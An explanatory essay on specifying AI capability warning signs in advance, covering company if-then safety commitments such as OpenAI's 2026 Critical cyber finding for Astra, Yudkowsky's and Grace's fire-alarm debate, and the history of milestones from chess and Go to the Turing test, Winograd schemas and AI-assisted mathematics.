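# Specifying in advance which AI capability milestones should count as warning signs

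## What does it mean to name a warning sign in advance, and why do it?

In AI safety, a warning sign is an ability that someone names before any AI system has it, as a reason to act once a system does. Companies write such signs into policy as if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical computer systems without human help. It would also halt if a model could devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Either halt would last until OpenAI had specified safeguards strong enough for such a model. OpenAI calls this level of hacking ability "Critical", and in April 2025 it stated that none of its models had reached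 it.

The promise has six parts:

| Part | Meaning | In OpenAI's hacking commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property one wants to know about but cannot observe directly | The ability to break into many well-defended systems unaided |
| Indicator | An observable result that serves as evidence about the construct | Scores on automated tests, with slower expert studies to check them |
| Cut-off | The value of the indicator that counts as a crossing | "Indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI sets beforehand |
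| Judge | Whoever decides that a model has crossed | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Response | What follows from a crossing | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of Critical standard |
| Deadline | When the response must be in place | During development, whatever the release plans; no number of days |

OpenAI can't try a model out on real power companies, so it runs tests. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. A capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do, including benchmarks and experiments with human participants. In safety work, it usually involves elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. OpenAI requires testers to use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software they can find. It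 still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weakened system to retrieve hidden text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. This steep rise does not by itself show that the later model could break into a bank, where nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support such an inference from a test score.

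Under the framework, a score above the cut-off starts a discussion rather than automatically triggering a halt. The Safety Advisory Group weighs what OpenAI calls the "totality of available evidence", including doubts about the tests, and can order further study before it recommends anything. Leadership can then accept or reject the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee. There are decent reasons for this discretion, since tests are often flawed and a rigid cut-off would sometimes force an unnecessary halt. But it also means the people who decide whether a warning sign has appeared work for the company that would have to stop.

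OpenAI had to act on this commitment within sixteen months. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, its first such finding for any model. Two days later, it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. Companies usually accompany a release with a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra is a similar launch document.

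So the warning sign worked up to a point. OpenAI repeated its 2025 definition almost word for word in August 2026, said publicly that a model might meet it, and then said that the model did. It also adopted new safeguards that it warned might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It is less clear that OpenAI carried out the halt it had promised. In August it paused only those internal activities that fell short of its new security controls, and it presented the controls as a way for further development to continue safely. The 2025 wording arguably permits this, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards.

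A company safety framework is a public policy that sets out such promises. It states which dangerous abilities the company watches for, at what level (the capability threshold) it will strengthen its safeguards, and who decides. Not every framework fills in all six parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, pairs thresholds with safeguards in a table. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. The policy therefore specifies a construct and a response but leaves the indicator and the cut-off to be settled later.

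### Why say it beforehand

One reason to name a warning sign in advance is that it makes political agreement easier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023 and set it out the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect it soon get protections soon if they are right, and those who think it will never arrive have to accept little more than some testing. He also pointed out that good safeguards take a long time to build, so a company that knows which ability will require them can start hiring before it has a model with that ability.

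In *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, the futurist David Wood (2023) gave a more personal reason for naming signs in advance. Naming a sign makes one's own view falsifiable. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can say, in effect, "I don't expect this, but if it happens I'll have to think again", and others can then hold them to it.

Both reasons depend on people acting on the sign when they see it, and the best-known essay on the subject argues that they won't.

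### The "no fire alarm" argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized people who proposed to start worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person in every area) once it was closer. He thought the moment they were waiting for would never come, as he wrote in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*.

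Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. They also ran eight groups of three real participants. If each participant had behaved as people do alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in only three of the eight, according to a passage of the study that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Beyond fire alarms*, a later reply to Yudkowsky. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and so everyone sees other people looking calm.

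Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm provides very little evidence of a fire. He could not recall a single alarm in his life that had turned out to be a real fire, and smoke under a door is a much better reason to leave. Yet people who sit still when they see smoke will walk out when they hear an alarm. He concluded that the alarm creates common knowledge, in which everybody knows that everybody else knows, so people can leave without looking foolish. On this view, people who call themselves "uncertain" about a risk are often misreading their own state of mind, and are held back by the thought of being the only one to act.

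He argued that no AI result can play that role, because every result is open to dispute. One of his reasons is historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If the people leading a field can't see a breakthrough coming, he reasoned, outsiders have no chance of reading the signs.

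The most durable part of the essay is probably its point about a selection effect. People don't know how hard various tasks are for a machine, so the impressive tasks that machines master first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could play superb chess with methods that hardly carried over to anything else. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as different because it was a product of fairly general techniques. But he granted that anyone could argue the opposite in public, and that nobody had a thousand other Earths to check against.

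At a conference where a panel of eminent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. Programs then scored 50 to 60% on these, and within months a new result had reached about 70%. That was still below the score the researcher had named, but probably closer to it than he or she had expected.

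The examples from flight and fission are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky admitted that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. More importantly, his argument is mostly about timing. It gives reason to doubt that any event would convince everyone that AGI is ten years away. A hacking threshold doesn't require that agreement, because people can check whether a particular model can break into a particular class of system without having a view on when general AI will arrive.

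### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the participant who was with other people still stayed put. The other people were actors told to stay calm, so the film is weaker evidence than it looks. In a second film, people heard an alarm and waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then moved promptly when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace suspected that alarms mostly help in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they give nervous people a reason to leave other than their own fear. In schools and dormitories, they are also backed by an institution that will object if anyone stays inside.

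Grace also doubted that people need an alarm before they act. Concern over the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew without any single event that let everyone voice worry without embarrassment. In both cases, a few people worried first, others argued with them, and evidence came in. Grace expected concern about AI to grow the same way. She thought people's dislike of standing out would make them respond more slowly than they should, but would come nowhere near stopping them from acting.

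One reader of the essay objected that this concedes the main point, because if alarms do not occur naturally and groups respond badly without them, then the lack of an alarm is the problem. The reader cited the COVID-19 pandemic and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence. Grace had listed COVID-19 among the risks that drew plenty of caution without an alarm. Both sides can claim COVID-19 as support, so it doesn't settle much, and Grace presented her history as a tentative impression. Neither of them has more than a handful of examples to show whether gradual concern arrives in time.

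The more useful part of Grace's reply is her remark that people build fire alarms. Before there is any fire, someone decides how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when it rings. A dean can then order students out of a dormitory at every alarm without feeling silly. For AI, Grace accordingly recommends what is in effect an if-then commitment. People should find measurable benchmarks before the social pressure starts, get those with authority to agree on what the benchmarks mean and which precautions should follow, then measure carefully and publish how far off the benchmarks are.

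Yudkowsky's argument leaves some room for a deliberately built alarm. He denied that any development would produce agreement by itself, but a built alarm requires people to agree only on the response, and to do so beforehand. He was pessimistic about that too. He expected that if anyone proposed a sign, the next person would propose a completely different one, and he thought that people able to respond well to a sign would mostly have acted without it. The Astra episode is a modest counterexample. A named sign did lead to announcements, tighter controls and a partial pause, but OpenAI did not need anyone else to agree on the sign.

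### Two ways for a sign to fail

A warning sign named in advance can fail because people explain it away after a system meets it, or because nobody recognises that a system has met it. The following sections examine both failures.

The first is the more familiar, because it resembles the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Two participants in Wood's survey on signs of an impending loss of control gave examples. One observed that people had treated protein folding as a landmark until AI had largely solved it. The other had once thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, was a good signal, but no longer did. People are sometimes right to lower their opinion of a sign afterwards because it really was a poor one, as Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue suggests. An honest correction and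 an excuse can look the same to outsiders, particularly if nobody wrote down beforehand what the result was supposed to show.

The second, less noticeable failure is a threshold so high, or so loosely worded, that no result ever obliges anyone to say that a model has crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, calls the Critical level for hacking "extremely high" and the level below it, "High", rather vague. The High level depends on whether a model automates attacks, and the critic worried that models might make human attackers far more effective well before they automated anything. Much of the damage could then occur without any model officially crossing the threshold.

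Warning signs work even less well when nobody is assigned to judge whether they have been met. One of the answers Wood collected was "the emergence of behavior that was not planned", and the person who gave it added that language models had already shown some. In June 2023, a reader of the list remarked that nearly everything on it had happened. None of those signs came with a cut-off or a planned response, and nobody was responsible for announcing that one had been met.

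## What happened to the milestones people named before?

Long before companies wrote if-then commitments, people named feats that would show that a machine could think. The usual account of what followed is the AI effect, in which people stop counting a feat as a sign of intelligence once a machine achieves it. Some of the record fits this account, but a good deal of it doesn't, often because the people who dismissed a feat were not the ones who had named it.

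### Where the complaint comes from

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, a chorus of critics replied that this was not thinking. She used the phrase "odd paradox", which people now attach to this complaint, for the slightly different situation in which other fields adopted the AI programs that worked and AI researchers were left with the problems they had not yet solved. That can happen without anyone denying that the programs were intelligent. *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (O'Toole, 2024) gives the example of programs that factor polynomials and integrate functions, which began as AI research and became a branch of algorithm design.

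The shortest version of the complaint is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. It first appeared in print in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler insisted in his *CV* that he had said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The 1979 wording is about the label on a research field, while Tesler's is about people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence and must therefore find another name for whatever a machine (or an animal) turns out to do. It's hard to settle which wording came first, because the earliest printed use of Tesler's version that O'Toole lists is from 2017.

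The best-known version of this complaint is that as soon as AI works, no one calls it AI anymore. Several popular books attribute it to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", but the quote may not be authentic. O'Toole could trace the attribution only to October 2011, just after McCarthy's death, although anonymous sayings such as "If it's useful, it isn't AI" had circulated since 1982. If McCarthy did make the complaint, he didn't think it applied to the most famous case.

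### Chess

In 1958 three pioneers of AI, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a more specific claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no, because a program that good would be a general intelligence and might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He called this a speculation and warned that his opinions might change. Still, his claim that a machine able to beat anyone at chess would also be able to do much else is clearer than most of the old claims.

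Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but it could only play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with fairly simple formulas that counted a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9 and adjusted for factors such as king safety. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the program could not even have answered "What is checkmate?"

Davis wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after an earlier match, in February 1996, which Kasparov won. He considered Hofstadter's speculation already "thoroughly disproved", but "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that his point would stand even if a later program took that advantage away, so he at least said beforehand that a defeat would not change his mind.

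Hofstadter also changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue had won a match. It had won only the opening game of the 1996 match when he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought, and now realized it didn't. The interview appeared in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature. He now dropped chess from that list but kept the other two, since they dealt with mortality, resignation and joy. He said that if a computer ever produced music or literature at an artistic level, he would feel it was a terrible thing.

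Simon stuck to his view and told the same reporter that "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", although he admitted he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. He had expected a computer to win by knowing where to look. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early.

After the 1997 match, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, saw "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not intelligent. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) largely agreed with them because the program was so narrow, but he rejected the popular reason, that it only searched blindly. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron is as blind as a search routine. If grandmasters mostly compare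 the board with 10,000 positions they have studied, we call that insight because they are unaware of doing it, but we would call it drudgery in a machine. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

Hofstadter said a machine can play chess without thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, saying in effect that an airplane does fly, so a machine that plays chess does think.

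McCarthy, whose name is attached to the complaint about moving goalposts, sided with the critics in this case. He thought the machine had reached the goal without doing what the goal was meant to test. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he recalled a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. He thought the field had behaved like geneticists who spent decades breeding flies for racing and ended up with very fast flies and only a little science. Early chess programs had considered only promising moves, as people do, and one Soviet program could also dismiss a move because it resembled one that had failed in a similar position. Programmers dropped both techniques when faster hardware made them unnecessary for winning. McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programs would have to win by better methods.

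### Go

In the 1996 article, before Deep Blue had won, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax return without getting an audit.

Two months after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) presented a computer victory over a human Go champion as a sign that AI was starting to match real intelligence. The reasoning was mostly based on the number of possible moves. A Go player has about 200 legal moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess. Even with shortcuts, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half per move to look fourteen moves ahead in Go. The search would also have been nearly useless, since nobody knew a simple formula for judging who was winning. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest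 Go programs, said that a program would have to "play smart like a person". The astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a win might take a hundred years or more.

It took nineteen years, until March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks, one that narrowed down the moves worth considering and another that estimated the chance of winning from a given position. So Fotland was right that brute force alone would fail, and the second network evaluated positions, which no simple formula could do.

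Several experts still played the result down. Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, called it "a relatively narrow achievement". Langford, in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, congratulated DeepMind but noted that one of AlphaGo's search methods was already known to suit Go unusually well, and that DeepMind's system for Atari games had done poorly on about a quarter of them. He mainly worried that excited news reports would lead to disappointment. Nielsen (2016) was more impressed, arguing in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, captured elements of human intuition and would have far-reaching consequences. None of the three is among the people who had talked up Go in the 1997 article, so the case is weak evidence that anyone changed their own standard.

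### The Turing test

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In 1950 he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also expected that by then people would have no qualms about saying that computers think, which is more or less the opposite of the AI effect. The New Atlantis treats this second prediction as his real answer to the original question.

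Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game properly in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited one group of students and another group online, and published their plan beforehand. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then chose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real person. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen 56% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the humans. Without the persona instructions, GPT-4.5 was chosen only 36% of the time.

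The study included as a baseline ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. ELIZA won 23% of its games, so interrogators were right about it 77% of the time, only seven points above Turing's mark of 70%. This suggests that Turing's prediction was not very demanding and that a five-minute chat is a fairly weak test.

The result got little attention. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025) says it "barely made the news" and treats this as a sign of shifting goalposts. Another explanation is that many experts had given up on the test decades earlier. The linguist Emily Bender grants that in 1950 open-ended conversation would have looked like very good evidence of thought, but argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the test only requires a machine to simulate conversation,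 and that ELIZA had made this apparent by 1966. Jones and Bergen were also cautious. They took the test to measure whether a program can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which is worth knowing for its own sake.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque, dissatisfied with the Turing test, proposed a replacement based on Winograd schemas, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. People resolve the pronoun easily. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern collected examples they had designed to defeat programs that relied on word statistics, hoping that a machine could reach human accuracy only with something like common sense.

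Guessing gives 50%, and the best entry in a 2016 competition scored 58%. By 2019, language models trained to predict huge amounts of text and then trained further on similar puzzles were scoring above 90%. In 2017 or a little earlier, Yudkowsky's panelist had been confident that 80 or 90% was more than two years away, and may have been narrowly right.

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, whose *WinoGrande* (2019) reported one of the scores of about 90%, suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the original puzzles. They built a set of 44,000 new puzzles and filtered out those that such patterns gave away. The best model scored at most 79% on these, compared with 94% for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis and Morgenstern joined several colleagues in accepting that machines had beaten their test. They concluded that a task can be a poor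 guide to the ability it stands in for. This is the clearest case here of people who set a milestone saying publicly that a machine had reached it and that they had been wrong about what reaching it would show.

### Research mathematics

Simon's 1957 forecasts also had a computer proving an important new theorem within ten years. More recent predictions have instead underestimated AI. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao saw some of the hardest problems and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. Within months, OpenAI's o3 solved more than a quarter of the benchmark, although Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access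 to its data.

Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model also solved the one remaining problem that no earlier AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

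Within a few more weeks at most, AI was also helping to solve open research problems, so skeptics could no longer object that it had only solved benchmark problems with known answers. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The same month, systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

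djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So these results can't be played down by saying that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, a job that might reward patience more than insight.

People also got used to the results quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November 2026 that an AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs would have been among the top results of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten it within days of its appearance. He was describing how fast the next result had arrived, not denying that this one was important or hard. A warning sign could lose its force in the same way even if nobody disputed it.

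### Has general AI already arrived?

Researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" partly in response to Deep Blue. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that they thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while focusing on games.

Since then the definition has become easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Science News recounts that as robots lagged behind, most researchers dropped the physical tasks and asked only for what a person can do at a computer. More recently, some have asked only for most of the *economically valuable* tasks among these. Both changes made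 the definition easier to meet, which is the opposite of what the AI effect would lead one to expect. But expectations have risen for the tasks that remain. Scientific American jokes that a system must now also write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market.

Whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on the definition. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's, and that machines should not have to be perfect, since no person is. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had reached a different answer in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by scoring models on ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored less than 60%, largely because it could not store new long-term memories. That model is now well out of date, but the dispute is not only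 about scores. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, and someone who believes that will not accept any result as evidence that AGI has arrived.

Bender maintains that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her account, the term began as a way to unite the varied topics of a grant proposal, and it now covers systems that predict protein shapes, match faces, recommend products and generate text. She argues that these are separate, purpose-built systems, and that the shared name makes them look like one thing that can learn anything. If she is right, the AI effect is also partly an illusion, because there was never a single "intelligence" for people to keep redefining. Her point is a good objection to lists that run from Deep Blue to protein folding as if they tracked one system's progress, but it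 applies less well to GPT-6 Astra, because the same model nearly completed FrontierMath's Tier 4 and, in OpenAI's judgment, crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

Reaching a milestone can have contractual consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a declaration that a panel of experts would have to verify. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The two companies gave the milestone an outside judge, which most safety thresholds lack. It is much less clear what the experts should measure and what result would be enough.

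### Who actually changed their mind?

Many statements quoted as broken promises only predicted when a milestone would be reached, without saying what reaching it would mean. One is Hut's estimate that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. Another is McDermott's remark to his students in 1996, which he acknowledged the next year, that computers would need many more years to challenge the best chess players.

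Other claims come from later accounts of what critics said. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. That would have been strange, since Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue from Carnegie Mellon University, had been beating grandmasters since 1988. Dreyfus did write in 1965 that no chess program could yet play even at an amateur level, but he was describing the programs of the time.

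Some critics never accepted these milestones as tests of machine intelligence. The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue in 1996 as no more important than a pocket calculator, because he thinks human intelligence requires consciousness. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* argues that computers don't think, however amazing their feats. A computer can do whatever people know how to order it to do, it says, so each feat demonstrates human progress in giving orders. Both views may be wrong, but neither critic changed his standard after a machine met it. However, no achievement could count against either view, so neither is useful to anyone looking for a warning sign.

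That leaves only a few people who demonstrably changed their minds, and they did not all move the same way. Kasparov went back and forth, and is probably the best example of the AI effect in a single person. He answered "No way" when asked in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought. After Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in 1996, he wrote in Time's *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE* that he had caught his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. By 2010 he described the machine as intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

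Hofstadter is the best example of the opposite. He had been a prominent critic of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, although *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reports that he had been voicing worries in private since at least 2014. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Kim, he described watching machines succeed at chess, then Go, then translation, and said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once thought anything close to a human mind was hundreds of years off. Now part of him thought machines would eclipse people in five years, and part of him thought twenty.

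Douglas Hofstadter judged ChatGPT by a standard he had set out decades earlier in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. ChatGPT still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd. But most of its output was coherent enough that he felt he had to start crediting its words with meaning, and therefore crediting it with ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. He found this terrifying and said he thought about it practically every day.

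## When is it reasonable to downgrade a milestone after it is met?

Hofstadter and Kasparov each came to see chess as weaker evidence of intelligence. An outsider can't easily tell whether they had learned something about chess or were protecting a belief about human beings, because most of the record fits both explanations.

People may downgrade a milestone after it is met because they want to keep believing that machines aren't intelligent. An experiment by Monin and Santoro, described by Stanford's business school, gives this some support. About 800 people read an article on either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. But the participants had never named a milestone,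 and the question was about humanity rather than intelligence.

It can also be reasonable to notice what matters only once there is something to compare it with. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay on when such shifts are justified, gives an example from a graduate seminar. A student had close human friends online whom they knew only through text. Thinking about AI companions made the student realise that these friendships had always carried an unspoken assumption that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other. *Summits and Goalposts* treats this as a discovery about friendship, and it does look like one.

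On the other reading, people learn that a machine can pass the test without the ability the test stood for. Bailey wrote in *Reframing the "AI Effect"* that people thought only a machine with human-level intelligence could win at chess, because people use so many of their abilities to play it, but then a narrow program won.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives the fullest defence of this reading in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could have learned many other things. A program doesn't need that ability, because its makers can "buy" the skill, as Chollet puts it, by building the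 knowledge in or training the program on as much data as they can get. He thinks the AI effect is a confusion of the engineers' intelligence with that of the program they made. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new ones.

The strength of Chollet's objection depends on how intelligence is defined. He cites a 2007 survey that condensed some 70 definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Deep Blue fails by that standard too. A system with enough skills in enough areas would pass, however inefficiently it acquired them. The objection is therefore very strong against a chess program, but against a modern language model it is strong mainly for people who accept that intelligence should be judged by efficiency. Scores do conceal differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress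 towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on Chollet's own puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of a justified downgrade. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has some broad ability. A system with the ability would pass a certain test with probability 0.9, and a system without it would pass with probability 0.05. After a pass, the probability that the system has the ability is

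(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67.

Now the person learns that search alone, without the broad ability, passes with probability 0.6. The same pass then gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14.

The system's behavior has not changed, but a pass is now only 1.5 times as likely with the ability as without it, down from 18 times.

Whether the downgrade is reasonable depends on where the 0.6 comes from. For Deep Blue, the evidence was independent of anyone's feelings about machines, since the engineers knew how the program chose its moves. For Winograd schemas, Sakaguchi and colleagues built new puzzles without the accidental patterns, and scores fell. If someone picks 0.6 because they were uncomfortable with the answer 0.67, the calculation is worthless even if the algebra is correct.

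In an intermediate case, someone suspects a shortcut but nobody has found one. Suppose that before the test, this person gave a 10% chance that search would pass with probability 0.6, and otherwise put the probability of passing without the ability at 0.05. Their overall probability that a system without the ability would pass is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105.

| Belief, before the test, about passing without the ability | Chance of such a pass | Probability of the ability after a pass |
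|---|---|---|
| Search certainly doesn't work | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 10% chance that search works | 0.105 | 0.49 |
| 50% chance that search works | 0.325 | 0.24 |
| Search certainly works | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| The ability makes no difference | 0.9 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the pass also raises the probability that search works from 10% to about 34%. A surprising pass is some evidence that the test was easier than it looked, so a modest downgrade is reasonable even before anybody has found the trick. This makes forecasting errors hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a large tournament, especially those with the best forecasting records, underestimated how well language models would do on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. That could mean that the models were more able than the forecasters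 thought or that the benchmarks were easier, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

Even the full downgrade leaves the probability at 0.14, a little above where it started. Bailey thought that solving chess implied nothing about progress towards human-level AI, which is the last row of the table and a stronger claim than "search works". Bailey also concluded that people could stop worrying about superintelligence, which doesn't follow from any row. A person who discovers that a test is useless returns to their starting estimate, and if 10% was reason to worry before, it still is.

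### How far people move in practice

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how much political experts changed their minds when events surprised them, and compared it with what Bayes' rule required. He divided the experts into "foxes", who weigh many considerations, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that surprised foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs changed their minds in the wrong direction.

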